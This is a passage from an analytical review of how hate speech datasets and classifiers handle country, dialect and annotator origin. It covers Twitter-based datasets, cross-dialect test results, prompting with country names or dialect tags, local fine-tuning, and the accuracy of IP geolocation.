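Tonneau and colleagues tried to use profile locations and tweet coordinates to identify the countries of people posting in English, Arabic and Spanish. They could do this only for Twitter posts whose ID numbers they could get. Some tweets were no longer available, and many users had given no usable location, but the countries the software did assign were usually correct.

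| | English | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled posts | 623,272 | 478,326 | 48,861 |
| Posts with a known country | 50,116 (8%) | 247,408 (52%) | 13,273 (27%) |
| Main over-represented countries | US, UK | Jordan | Chile, Spain |
| Under-represented countries | India, Nigeria, Pakistan | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru |

A country is over-represented here if its share of the authors is larger than both its share of the language's speakers and its share of the language's Facebook and Instagram users. Richer countries tended to be over-represented and poorer ones under-represented.

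The evidence is thinnest for English, where 92% of the posts have no known country. Nearly half of the English datasets contain no tweets, because their creators used sites such as Reddit and YouTube or wrote the examples themselves. Tonneau and colleagues expect other sites to be skewed too, but they couldn't check. Tweets with no known country may differ from the rest, since people in some countries may be more willing to share their location. The Spanish result comes from only four datasets, so one more dataset could change the ranking.

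The survey covers only public research datasets. Companies such as Meta also train classifiers on private data, which may come from a different mix of countries.

### How one dataset can shift a language's total

Part of the imbalance comes from relying on Twitter, whose users are a poor sample of a language's speakers. Twitter was the only source for 11 of the 12 Arabic datasets and 6 of the 7 Spanish ones.

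If Twitter's user base alone explained where authors came from, each country's share of authors would match its share of Twitter users. For English, the correlation between the two shares was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, but Tonneau and colleagues still found large gaps between them. A correlation can be that high when the same country leads both lists by far, even if its lead is much bigger in one. The correlation was only 0.43 for Spanish and 0.21 for Arabic, which suggests that researchers' choices mattered more in those languages.

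Most of the Arabic result comes from one decision about where to collect tweets. The largest Arabic dataset consists of 403,688 tweets, collected by searching for users in Jordan's main cities. They make up 84% of the labelled Arabic posts in the survey, though Jordan has about a tenth of Egypt's population.

Chile's share comes mainly from a dataset that Arango, Pérez and colleagues (2022) describe in *Multilingual Resources for Offensive Language Detection*. They asked seven Chilean students for words and phrases that might turn up hateful posts, and got 132. Some were offensive, and others were neutral terms for groups that people argue about, such as Haitians. They then searched with these terms for Spanish tweets from the area around Chile. The resulting 9,834 tweets make up a fifth of the labelled Spanish posts in the survey.

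Each team intended to study one country and said so. A problem arises when a developer pools everything labelled "Arabic" and treats it as typical of Arabic speakers. A developer who knows where each dataset came from can correct for this, for example by using the same number of posts from each country. This is much harder in English, because English dataset creators almost never mention a country.

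### Labels from another country

The people who label the posts may come from a different country than the people who wrote them. Tonneau and colleagues checked whether the creators of each dataset reported where both its posts and its annotators came from, leaving out datasets of invented examples. For 66% of the Spanish datasets and 63% of the Arabic ones, the creators reported both origins, and the two at least partly matched. The creators reported both for none of the English datasets.

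Researchers working on Arabic may be more careful about where annotators come from because a Syrian may not understand a post in Moroccan Arabic, while an American can read a post from Lagos without noticing what he has missed. Creators of English datasets often name only the crowdsourcing site where they hired annotators, and these sites have workers in many countries.

In 2018, Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues published a widely used dataset of 80,000 labeled English tweets. The largest group of their annotators, 48%, came from Venezuela. A Venezuelan who learned English at school is less likely than a British annotator to know how people use "Paki" in Bradford. This doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, and many of the tweets were probably easy to judge.

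Even a stated origin can be vague. For one Arabic dataset about religious hatred, the researchers accepted any Arabic-speaking worker with an IP address in the Middle East. This checked workers' location but not their locale, so a Lebanese worker could label Saudi slang.

*An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025) describes a panel of two Tunisians, an Egyptian, a Jordanian and a Qatari. Between one and five of them labelled each tweet, depending on who understood the dialect, which should reduce misunderstandings. However, the project's leader settled disagreements and chose one final label for each tweet, so a classifier trained on those labels can't learn when Tunisians and Qataris read a tweet differently.

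Annotators from the author's country understand the post better, but they may also share local prejudices. Arango and colleagues cite a tweet calling the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of Chile and Argentina, a useless expense. Their Chilean annotators recognized it as hate speech. With milder remarks, the verdict might depend on whether any of the three annotators was Mapuche.

### How gaps in the data become errors

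Suppose a classifier was trained mainly on American and British tweets. People in Nigeria often direct online hatred at the Fulani, an ethnic group that Americans and Britons rarely mention. The training data therefore contains few insults against the Fulani, so the classifier scores them low and the platform leaves them up. Adding more Nigerian examples to the training data would help.

Missing data can also lead to over-enforcement, as with *fregar*, and adding more posts from Spain would only make this worse.

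However many Australian posts a developer collects, a classifier trained on the American labels in CREHate could learn that an Australian slur is harmless. The remedy is to have Australians label the posts.

### Training on one country's Spanish and testing on another's

Arango and colleagues tested how well classifiers performed when the country changed. They trained three published systems on either their Chilean tweets or a general Spanish dataset, then tested them on the other. They also tried training on English. The scores below are the percentage of times a system rates a random offensive tweet above a random harmless one, so 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

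| Training data | Test data | Best of the three systems |
|---|---|---|
| General Spanish | Chilean | 53 |
| English | Chilean | 61 |
| Chilean | General Spanish | 64 |
| English | General Spanish | 73 |

A simpler classifier trained on Chilean tweets scored between 72 and 80 on other Chilean tweets, depending on the kind of offence. General Spanish data was therefore almost useless for classifying Chilean tweets, at least with these systems.

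Chilean vocabulary alone does not seem to explain the systems' poor results on Chilean tweets. The tweets do contain local insults such as *flaite*, a scornful word for poor or uneducated people. But the systems did slightly better on them after training on English than after training on general Spanish, which is closer to Chilean Spanish.

Something other than the variety of Spanish must have contributed to these results. The general Spanish dataset is about hatred of women and immigrants, while more than a third of the Chilean tweets are about domestic politics. The two teams also used different labelling rules. The English and general Spanish datasets came from the same project and covered the same two subjects, which may be why English training data worked best on general Spanish. The results also aren't a clean comparison of Chile with Spain, because most of the general Spanish tweets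 have no known location.

The tweets also show why a list of local words isn't enough to identify hate speech. Chileans use the same vulgar phrase about somebody's mother to insult a referee and to say how much they miss a stadium. When Arango and colleagues labelled every tweet that contained an offensive search word as hate speech, they did no better than random guessing.

Tonneau and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Galo Castillo-López, Arij Riabi and Djamé Seddah, who found that classifiers detect hate speech better in some Spanish dialects than in others. Three Latin Americans labelled the tweets in the study's new dataset, which came from both Latin America and Spain. Some of the classifiers' apparent errors on tweets from Spain could therefore be judgments that Spaniards would have agreed with.

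### Four countries that tweet in English

A fairer test would use the same platform, day and labelling rules for every country. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this. It uses random tweets from 21 September 2022, 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English. Three annotators labelled every tweet under strict guidelines, so the labels should reflect one definition of hate speech more than each country's opinions.

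They measured *average precision*, which is 100% if a classifier scores every hateful tweet above all the others.

| Country | Hateful tweets | Best average precision | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 43% | Perspective API |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 31% | One trained on Nigerian tweets |
| US | 0.5% | 12% | Perspective API |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 9% | Perspective API |

The best result for English as a whole was 10%, which doesn't show how much results varied between countries. Classifiers did much better on Indian tweets than on American ones, which is surprising if American posts dominate the training data.

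Tonneau and colleagues think the kind of hatred affects classifier performance more than the amount of data does. Much of the American hate speech was political, a kind that research datasets tend to neglect. In India, 41% of hate speech was about religion, mostly attacks on Muslims, and the Indian datasets match the local targets better. Across the 12 samples, classifiers did better where the targets in the datasets more closely matched those in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76). The number of labelled posts was not significantly related to performance.

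Part of India's lead may come from the use of average precision as the measure. A classifier that ranked tweets at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful tweets, which is higher in India. The best results for India and the US were both about 25 times their country's random baseline. The results for Kenya are especially uncertain because the sample contained only 31 hateful tweets.

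The best evidence for local training data comes from Nigeria, where a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets scored 31% and Perspective scored 9%. The comparison somewhat favours the local classifier, because the HateDay guidelines partly reused the definition behind its training labels. In India, the best openly available classifier scored only 8%, while Perspective scored 43%. A local classifier can therefore perform much better or much worse than Perspective, and a developer has to test it on ordinary local posts to find out which.

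All of these classifiers date from 2024 or earlier, and the two general language models tested were small even then, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

### What newer datasets record about country

Tonneau and colleagues' survey recommended that researchers collect posts from a known country, for example by using local search words, and recruit annotators from the same country. It also recommended that dataset creators describe the annotators, publish an anonymized version of each dataset, and share the full version under conditions that protect users. Protecting users limits the collection of posts with known locations, because a location that helps a developer check coverage can also help someone identify the author.

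Several newer datasets follow at least part of this advice. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 African languages and treats Algerian and Moroccan Arabic as separate languages. Native speakers who knew the local culture labelled the tweets. The two Arabic varieties have 5,884 tweets in total, compared with more than 400,000 from Jordan, but Algeria was among the countries that older datasets had neglected.

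AfriHate also shows that a country can be too large a unit. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. When Muhammad and colleagues collected Hausa tweets containing words like this, most of the tweets were neutral. In other cases, AfriHate still groups several countries together. For example, it has one dataset for Swahili, which people speak in Kenya, Tanzania and at least five other countries.

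Pooling data across languages seemed to help where data was scarce. One model scored 54 out of 100 on Algerian Arabic after training on Algerian tweets alone, and 63 after training on all 15 languages, but another model reached 61 with only the Algerian tweets. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, scored about 79 with just 20 labelled examples. Across all the languages, however, the model trained on the pooled data scored higher than GPT-4o, 78 to 71. For a variety with little data, a capable general model may be a better starting point than a classifier trained on a small dataset.

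Spanish coverage is growing more slowly. Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante added about 1,000 Mexican video clips in 2026, which is useful because nearly all the earlier datasets contain only text. But *Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish* (2024) reports only one available hate speech dataset in the variety spoken around Buenos Aires and Montevideo. A classifier that depends on such datasets has had little chance to learn how Uruguayans use *negrito*.

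### Who wrote and labelled the Turkish data

Turkish has three times as many labelled posts as Spanish in the survey, and two-thirds of them come from one dataset.

| Turkish material | Posts | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets on religion, gender, race, politics and sport | 100,000 | Students, five per tweet |
| Instagram comments, many of them homophobic | 31,290 | Two researchers |
| Tweets naming groups such as Jews (two datasets) | 11,224 | Two people, with a third for disagreements |
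| Tweets on refugees and the Israel–Palestine conflict | 6,923 | Not given in the survey |
| Tweets on refugees and a treaty on violence against women | 2,484 | Students and staff of the Hrant Dink Foundation |

The survey's descriptions of these datasets don't mention speakers in Germany or Cyprus. A search for tweets in Turkish would probably find some from Berlin and Nicosia, but no label would identify them for a developer who wanted to test a classifier on them.

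The newest material also centres on Turkey. In *SarcasTraps*, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) collected 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a large Turkish discussion site, and three native speakers labelled them for hatred and sarcasm. One entry about Syrians at an Istanbul beach calls them "Ansar" and "our brothers". The Ansar were the people of Medina who took in Muhammad and his followers, and Turkish politicians have used the word when talking about hosting Syrian refugees. A reader who grew up in Berlin might miss the allusion and think the entry is friendly.

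In *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca*, Altinok (2025), an independent researcher in Berlin, presents the Turkish Hate Map and describes it as the most extensive Turkish hate speech dataset available. For TrGLUE, a companion set of general language tests, Altinok used ten native speakers at an Istanbul company. That is a sensible choice for Turkish as spoken in Turkey, but it doesn't help much with the Turkish spoken in Berlin.

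Classifiers did poorly on Turkish in HateDay, even though most Turkish speakers live in Turkey and all three Turkish annotators were from there. The best classifier, Perspective, doesn't officially support Turkish and had an average precision of only 6.5%. The best openly available Turkish classifier scored 1.9%. If human moderators had read the 10% of tweets with the highest scores, they would have found 70% to 90% of the hate speech in most of the languages and countries, but only 40% in Turkish.

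## Whether knowing the country or dialect improves a system's judgments

Telling a classifier that a Turkish post comes from Berlin takes only a few words, far less work than spending months collecting and labelling Turkish posts from there. This information can improve the classifier's verdict only if people in Berlin would judge the post differently from people elsewhere and the classifier can predict how their judgments differ. It adds little if the post already shows its origin, for example through dialect.

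Developers can name the place in a prompt, train the system on texts from that place, or add a component that adjusts its judgments for particular groups of people.

### Naming a country in the prompt

Lee and colleagues tested five language models on the 1,580 posts in CREHate, including a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. They asked whether each post was hate, without mentioning a country, and compared the answers with each country's majority label. To limit the effect of wording, they averaged the results over ten versions of the question. GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the American labels and 74.65% of the Singaporean ones. The gap remained on posts where a country's five annotators all agreed (95% for the US and 87% for Singapore), so disagreement among annotators doesn't fully explain it.

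The researchers then added a country to GPT-4's question, asking for example whether the post was hate "in Singapore".

| Labels from | No country named | Same country named | Singapore named |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 79.7% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| US | 80.6% | 80.3% | 79.6% |
| Australia | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| South Africa | 78.0% | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Singapore | 74.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

Naming the right country did not improve GPT-4's accuracy for any of the five countries, and accuracy on Singapore's labels fell to 73.27%. Adding the country names changed 6.5% to 8% of its answers, or roughly 100 to 125 posts. Because there are only two possible labels, each changed answer either corrects a mistake or makes a new one. If 112 answers changed when the question named Singapore, about 45 were corrections and 67 were new mistakes.

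GPT-4 also predicted Singapore's labels no better when the question named Singapore than when it named the UK (73.5%) or the US (73.3%). It seems to have answered slightly differently whenever the question named a country, without drawing on much knowledge of that country.

GPT-4 also had little room to improve. For every country except Singapore, its agreement was already within about three points of the 81% agreement between randomly mixed panels.

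This version of GPT-4 is now three years old and far behind current models. Cai and Zafarani (2025), in *Seeing Hate Differently*, used the same posts for the related task of predicting how each annotator had labelled a post. When they gave Llama 2, a small model from 2023, the annotator's nationality, religion, sex and other background, its accuracy went from 57.2% to 56.8%. When they instead showed it some of the annotator's earlier labels, accuracy rose to 61.5%.

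GPT-5 reached 71% on this task, compared with 76% to 77% for much smaller models trained on CREHate. This comparison doesn't show whether the background information helped GPT-5, so it isn't a repeat of the country-name test.

Cai and Zafarani also report that two Singaporeans agreed with each other less often than a Singaporean and an American did. If so, even a model that perfectly predicted average opinion in Singapore would often be wrong about a particular Singaporean's opinion.

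### Prompts that supply local knowledge

Lee and colleagues suggested that background information about a country might work better than its name alone. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested an intermediate approach, an instruction to consider a country's cultural norms.

The benchmark covers seven South-East Asian countries. In one part, a user asks for content that encourages something people in a country are not supposed to do, such as breaking a local taboo. Four annotators labelled each request and response, following guidelines to treat a text as unsafe if it was culturally inappropriate for people living in that country. The labels therefore reflect local norms as well as the meaning of words.

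Safety classifiers and general models scored about 36 points lower on a 100-point scale on these requests than on general safety prompts. The drop was almost the same in English as in the regional languages, so poor language skills don't explain it. Part of the drop may come from the measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to be lower when a smaller share of the items is harmful.

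The researchers then told three general models to consider the relevant country's norms. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost when judging the requests.

| Model | Requests in English | Requests in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-SEA-LION-v4 27B | +3.5 | +7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.6 | −2.7 |
| GPT-4o | −0.2 | −1.5 |

SEA-LION is a version of Google's Gemma model trained on a large amount of South-East Asian text. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the instruction helps only a model that already knows the region. This is plausible, but they didn't try the instruction on ordinary Gemma, which did about as well as SEA-LION when neither had it, so something else about Gemma could explain SEA-LION's gain. The instruction did improve all three models' judgments of responses, as opposed to requests, by 0.2 to 3.2 points.

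A prompt can also contain the missing knowledge itself. *Explain the Flag* (2026) combines a language model with curated lists of hateful terms in Greek, English and French. The combination did better than the language model alone but still tended to flag borderline expressions.

*Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) tested whether models could define queer slang in 1,024 English sentences. The models did better when the prompt mentioned slang and when it included the whole sentence. In the sample the researchers checked by hand, the models gave no completely wrong definitions once the prompt included the sentence, though some definitions still missed cultural nuances.

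Neither study compares countries, and the slang study is about definitions, not harm judgments. But a classifier that misreads *fregar* has a similar problem. A note that the verb means "bother" in Ecuador would probably help more than the words "in Ecuador" alone, because the note would work even if the classifier hadn't learned Ecuadorian usage in training.

The difficulty is choosing which notes on regional words to include in the prompt. *Mod-Guide* (2026), a system that gives feedback on insensitive speech about Indigenous and religious minorities, searches a collection of texts from those communities and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. A platform could select its notes the same way.

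Even a good local policy is of limited use to a model that reads the language poorly. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tests classifiers on policies and conversations for African users. In its tests, Llama Guard 3 scored 50 out of 100 in English and 38 when both the policy and the conversation were in an African language.

### Dialect tags in Arabic

For Arabic, a developer can give a system the dialect instead of the country. Zaghouani and colleagues built a dataset of 24,051 prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and the Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan dialects. Native speakers wrote the prompts, labelled them safe or unsafe, and sorted them into seven subjects, such as self-harm, fraud and hate speech.

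The researchers tested seven systems with and without a tag naming the dialect. They trained three on 16,836 of the prompts and gave the other four, general language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, only 14 examples. The scores are F1, which combines the share of a system's flags that are correct with the share of harmful text it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

| System | Safe or unsafe, without → with tag | Kind of harm, without → with tag |
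|---|---|---|
| MARBERTv2, trained | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Word-frequency classifier, trained | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.85 → 0.85 |
| Multilingual-e5, partly trained | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.78 → 0.78 |
| Fanar 9B, prompted | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| Jais 2 8B, prompted | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.60 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.57 → 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.74 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.61 |

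The results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that a dialect tag helps only when developers build it into the model's "representation layer", not when they put it in a prompt. MARBERTv2, the model that is supposed to benefit, gained 0.01 on one task and nothing on the other. Three of the four prompted models also gained 0.01 on the same task. MARBERTv2's tag was itself just a word in front of the text, but unlike the prompted models, MARBERTv2 could learn from thousands of tagged examples.

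The tag probably added so little because the text already contained the same information. Native speakers agreed almost perfectly about which dialect a prompt was in, and a trained model can pick up the same clues. A tag might be more useful for short posts with no dialect words, but the researchers didn't report separate results for those posts.

The dataset is also a poor test of the problem with "Paki" or *fregar*. It has no safe examples under hate speech in any dialect, so it can't show whether a tag would stop a classifier from flagging a word that is a slur in Syria but harmless in Morocco. The researchers also tried to keep meanings the same across varieties. A high score therefore shows that a system understands harmful requests in a dialect, not that it has learned where Moroccan and Syrian norms differ.

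Moroccan Arabic had the weakest results. MARBERTv2 scored 0.85 at telling safe Moroccan prompts from unsafe ones, compared with at least 0.95 for each of the other varieties. The dataset has slightly more Moroccan prompts than Egyptian ones, so the researchers attribute the low score to a shortage of North African Arabic in the model's original training text rather than to a lack of Moroccan prompts.

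But the Moroccan prompts were also a harder test than some of the others. In Algerian and Palestinian Arabic, all the safe prompts are about adult content and none of the unsafe ones are, so a classifier can tell them apart by subject alone. The safe Moroccan prompts are about self-harm, violence and harassment, like many of the unsafe ones. Syrian Arabic is a fairer comparison because it also has safe prompts on those subjects. The dataset has about twice as many Syrian prompts as Moroccan ones, and MARBERTv2 scored 0.96 on the Syrian prompts, so its weakness in Moroccan seems real.

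When sorting prompts by kind of harm, MARBERTv2 chose the right category for 81% of them in both dialects. Yet the gap in F1 scores is even larger here, with 0.69 for Moroccan and 0.80 for Algerian. The F1 score is an average over categories, and the Moroccan data contains no adult content. If the model wrongly chose that category even once, the calculation may have included a zero for it, which would lower the Moroccan average.

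Without any tag, larger assistants mostly avoided harmful answers. When the researchers sent 500 harmful prompts to seven models, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 0.2% for Qwen3.6-plus to 4.6% for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are probably too low, because GPT-5.2 judged the answers and missed some that a human considered unsafe.

### Training on local examples

Local training data has produced larger gains than country names or tags. *Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish* compares a locally trained classifier with three general models on replies to Argentine news posts. Researchers built the local classifier by training BETO, a general Spanish model, on about five million unlabelled tweets from the region and then on labelled comments. The unlabelled tweets alone raised its score from 57 to 61 in preliminary tests.

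The prompt for the general models included the tweets' dialect (Rioplatense Spanish) and country (Argentina), a definition of hate speech, and 12 worked examples.

| System | Flags that were right | Hate speech found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BETO, locally trained | 73% | 56% | 64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39% | 61% | 48 |
| Mixtral | 25% | 84% | 39 |
| Aya | 12% | 93% | 21 |

The researchers didn't test a prompt that left out the variety, so the study can't show what effect naming it had. But naming the variety and giving a dozen examples worked less well than training on about 36,000 local comments, at least with models from 2024 or earlier.

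GPT-3.5 detected hatred of LGBT people better than BETO, scoring 50 to BETO's 46. After the murder of a trans woman, one commenter wrote that her autopsy shouldn't mention a prostate. BETO missed this, but GPT-3.5 and Mixtral identified it as mockery of her gender identity. The comment contains no slur or Argentine slang, so understanding it takes general knowledge more than local vocabulary.

Local slang caused other errors. Both models misread *gaver*, a vulgar word for penis with its syllables reversed, as an insult to Peruvians. Still, the general models usually did at least as well on comments with regional words as on those without. Many of the regional words are insults, which makes hate speech easier to spot. One is *trola*, which means a lie in Spain but is a slur for women in Argentina.

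Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested local training for a safety classifier in Taiwan, which shares Mandarin with several other places. In *TWGuard*, they trained Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 Taiwanese prompts. The share of harmful prompts the classifier missed fell from 44% to 6%, and the share of harmless ones it flagged fell from 2.6% to 0.2%.

These gains are probably larger than a platform would see. The 665 test prompts came from the same collection as the training data, and about half of the collection's harmful prompts were machine-written variations on harmless ones. Mandarin also isn't among Llama Guard 3's listed supported languages, so some of the improvement may come from learning Mandarin rather than how people in Taiwan use it.

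The errors that the training fixed are better evidence that local usage matters. About 69% of the harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 missed phrased an attack as an innocent question, a habit from Taiwanese forums. Chu and colleagues also examined Qwen3Guard, which had been trained on roughly 107,000 Mandarin prompts. In its stricter setting, it wrongly flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them about politics. One asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president.

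Qwen3Guard presumably interpreted the wording of that request correctly but applied a stricter norm about political speech. Local training can therefore change a classifier's norms along with its vocabulary, whether or not the developer intends it to. The change in norms was an improvement in Taiwan, where people discuss politics freely, but labels from a more restrictive place could train a classifier to block the same request.

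When Chu and colleagues trained the classifier on only 1,078 prompts, half of them harmful, it missed even fewer harmful prompts than the full version did, though it flagged 1.7% of harmless ones. This is encouraging for varieties such as Honduran Spanish, for which nobody is likely to label 16,000 examples soon.

Training examples still have to resemble what people post. *NaijaHate* (2024) found that training on its own Nigerian tweets worked better than training on American data or prompting GPT-3.5. But classifiers trained on two other Nigerian datasets did poorly.

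### A correction for uncertain cases

A developer could also have a system judge the text separately and use information about people mainly when the text is unclear. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, built a model that does this.

The model predicts whether a particular annotator will call a comment hateful. It uses the annotator's demographic background, not the commenter's country, so it is closer to judging by audience than by speaker. It doesn't test whether knowing the speaker's country improves judgments.

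An ordinary text classifier first gives each label a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The model then measures how uncertain the classifier is:

$$u = \frac{-\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log K}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$ and $K$ is the number of labels. The value of $u$ is 0 when the classifier is certain and 1 when it considers all labels equally likely. A gate, $\alpha$, turns this into a number between 0 and 1, and the final scores are the text scores plus a gated correction:

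$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{u-\tau}{T}\right), \qquad z = z_{\text{text}} + \alpha r$$

The correction $r$ depends on both the comment and the annotator's background. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $\tau$ is the uncertainty at which the gate is half open, and $T$ controls how abruptly it opens.

For one dataset, the best settings were $\tau = 0.55$ and $T = 0.08$. Suppose an annotator's background lowers the score for "hateful" by 1 relative to "not hateful".

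| | Confident case | Uncertain case |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "hateful" from the text | 98% | 55% |
| Uncertainty, $u$ | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Gate, $\alpha$ | 0.006 | 0.996 |
| Probability after the correction | 98% | 31% |

The same background reverses the uncertain verdict but does not change the confident one. With these settings, the gate is half open when the text classifier's confidence is about 87%.

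Cai and Zafarani compared this design with other ways of adding an annotator's background. They used two English datasets, Measuring Hate Speech and POPQUORN, which has many comments that people disagree about. The table shows how many points each method gained or lost compared with using the text alone. On this scale, 50 is guessing and 100 is a perfect ranking.

| Method | Measuring Hate Speech | POPQUORN |
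|---|---|---|
| Background in a prompt, three models without extra training | −2.2 to +1.8 | −8.1 to −2.2 |
| Background in a prompt, two small models trained on the data | +0.5 to +0.6 | +2.4 to +7.5 |
| Background as special words, two trained classifiers | −0.1 to +0.2 | −0.2 to +2.4 |
| Gated correction, the same two classifiers | +0.2 to +0.3 | +2.1 to +4.2 |

Putting the background in a prompt made the untrained models worse in five of six tests. The largest gain was 7.5 points, in a small model that was weak to begin with. Its score rose from 61 to 69, still below the 72 that one of the trained classifiers scored from the text alone.

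The gated correction was more reliable, but the gate may not be the main reason. Without the gate, one classifier ranked comments slightly better (87.5 instead of 87.4) but did slightly worse at final yes-or-no decisions. Cai and Zafarani think most of the benefit comes from keeping the correction separate, so that strong clues in the text don't outweigh it.

The correction helped most on comments that annotators disagreed about, and could make the results worse when they all agreed. The researchers also shuffled the backgrounds among the annotators to test whether they contained real information. In one test with unusually divisive comments, a simpler model scored 64.7 from the text alone, 66.0 with the real backgrounds and 64.5 with the shuffled ones.

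A platform could adapt this idea by looking up a speaker's country, or asking about the audience, only when the text is unclear. Cai and Zafarani describe their model as a research tool, not a moderation system, and say real-world uses of demographic data would need informed consent and strong privacy protection.

The gate has an important weakness when countries share a language. A classifier trained mostly on posts from Spain might assign a 97% probability that an Ecuadorian's use of *fregar* is sexist. With the settings above, the gate would be about 1% open, and knowing the speaker's country would change almost nothing. Tasawong and colleagues found that the safeguard models they examined tended to be overconfident about culturally sensitive texts, often scoring them as clearly safe or clearly harmful. A developer could avoid this by opening the gate for any post containing a word known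 to vary by country, but that again requires a good list of such words.

### Errors that a country name can't fix

Many moderation errors have little to do with the speaker's country. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested classifiers on a larger sample of tweets from the day HateDay covers. Even GPT-5.1 couldn't find most of the hate speech without flagging a lot of acceptable posts. Of the tweets that the best classifiers scored in the top 0.5%, an average of 38% were offensive but not hateful. Other false alarms were tweets that only quoted or mentioned hate speech.

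A classifier can't use a country name to distinguish swearing at a referee from attacking an ethnic group. Human annotators agreed only moderately about where offensive language becomes hate speech, which limits how accurate any classifier can be on these tweets.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using AI to choose which posts human reviewers see first, because classifiers are better at ranking posts than at judging them. Even if a dialect label doesn't improve the classifier's score, it could help at that stage by letting a platform send a Moroccan post to a Moroccan reviewer, as Meta's Arabic routing system is meant to do.

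## Guessing where a speaker is from: accuracy and privacy

A platform can send a Moroccan post to a Moroccan reviewer only if it knows that the post is Moroccan. Most users don't say where they are from, so the platform has to guess from their connection, their account or their writing. Some of these signals show a person's location. Others are better clues to their locale. For the man from Quito, who lives in Madrid and is in Berlin for work, they give at least three answers:

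| Signal | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| IP address | Germany, or wherever his VPN server is |
| Device location | Germany |
| Account country | Spain, or Ecuador if he never updated it |
| Self-reported profile | Whatever he chose to write |
| Variety | Ecuador or a neighbouring country, if he writes enough |
| Topics | Spain, because he writes about his Madrid neighbourhood |

### Connections, devices and accounts

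Every visit to a website involves an IP address, so a platform always has this clue to the speaker's location. Several companies sell databases that match ranges of addresses to places. One of them, MaxMind, estimates in *Geolocation accuracy* that its products identify the right country 99.8% of the time.

An independent test broadly supports this. Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, checked four databases against 37,302 observations from known places in 175 countries. Each database put fewer than 1% of them in the wrong country, but the errors were clustered. Two databases each placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the US, so a platform that relied on either would have judged all those users by American usage.

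The databases are much worse at finding a place within a country. The median error was 179 to 207 km on mobile networks and 3 to 16 km on fixed ones. In Africa, about two-thirds or more of the locations were wrong by over 100 km. One reason, according to MaxMind's *IP geolocation accuracy*, is that a mobile address can pass within minutes between users hundreds of kilometres apart. An IP address is therefore a poor way to tell whether *aboki* is the northern Nigerian word for "friend" or the southern insult.

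These figures also leave out people who hide their location. Nabi and colleagues excluded addresses that probably belonged to VPNs, and MaxMind can locate a VPN's server but not the person using it. Even a correct location may not help, as with the man from Quito who is in Berlin.

A phone can often report its own position to within a few metres, even when the user is on a VPN. Like an IP address, that position can suggest the wrong origin for someone who is travelling or has emigrated. Few people share their position publicly, and Tonneau and colleagues cite a Twitter estimate that only 1–2% of tweets carry coordinates. Coordinates are also far more precise than a harm judgment needs, because the meaning of a slur doesn't vary from street to street.

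The account country might come from a sign-up form, a phone number or a payment card. A short trip doesn't affect it, and neither does a VPN, unless the platform originally filled it in from the IP address. Emigrants may keep an old number or card for years. Their account country is then no longer where they live, but it may still be a good guide to how they talk.

Many users also describe their location in their profile. Tonneau and colleagues ran these descriptions through Google's geocoding tool, which matches text to places. It found a country for about two-thirds of them, and 92% to 96% of the matches the researchers checked were correct. Most failures were unavoidable because the text named no identifiable place, but the tool also missed flag emojis and nicknames such as "Down Under".

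To measure precision, the researchers checked whether the tool had understood the user's location description, not whether the user lived there, so a man in Leeds who writes "Lahore" counts as a correct match. They checked only 50 matches per language, so one error moves the figure by two points. The few errors came from descriptions that named more than one place. An emigrant might naturally write "Quito / Madrid", so the tool may be least reliable for the people whose country is already hardest to guess.

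### Variety and topics

Speakers keep their variety of a language when they travel, and a VPN can't disguise it. But to use it to guess where someone is from, a system has to recognize how people in different places talk.

Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Es igual pero no es lo mismo*, tested nine language models on seven varieties of Spanish. Each model answered 30 multiple-choice questions as a native speaker of each variety. One question asked for the everyday word for beans, which is *caraotas* on the Caribbean mainland. GPT-4o got 29 right as a speaker from Spain, but 21 to 24 as a speaker from the Andes, the Caribbean islands, the Caribbean mainland, Chile, or Mexico and Central America. A much smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, got 18 for Spain and 10 to 13 for those five. Some questions had only two options, so the lowest scores may be little better than guessing.

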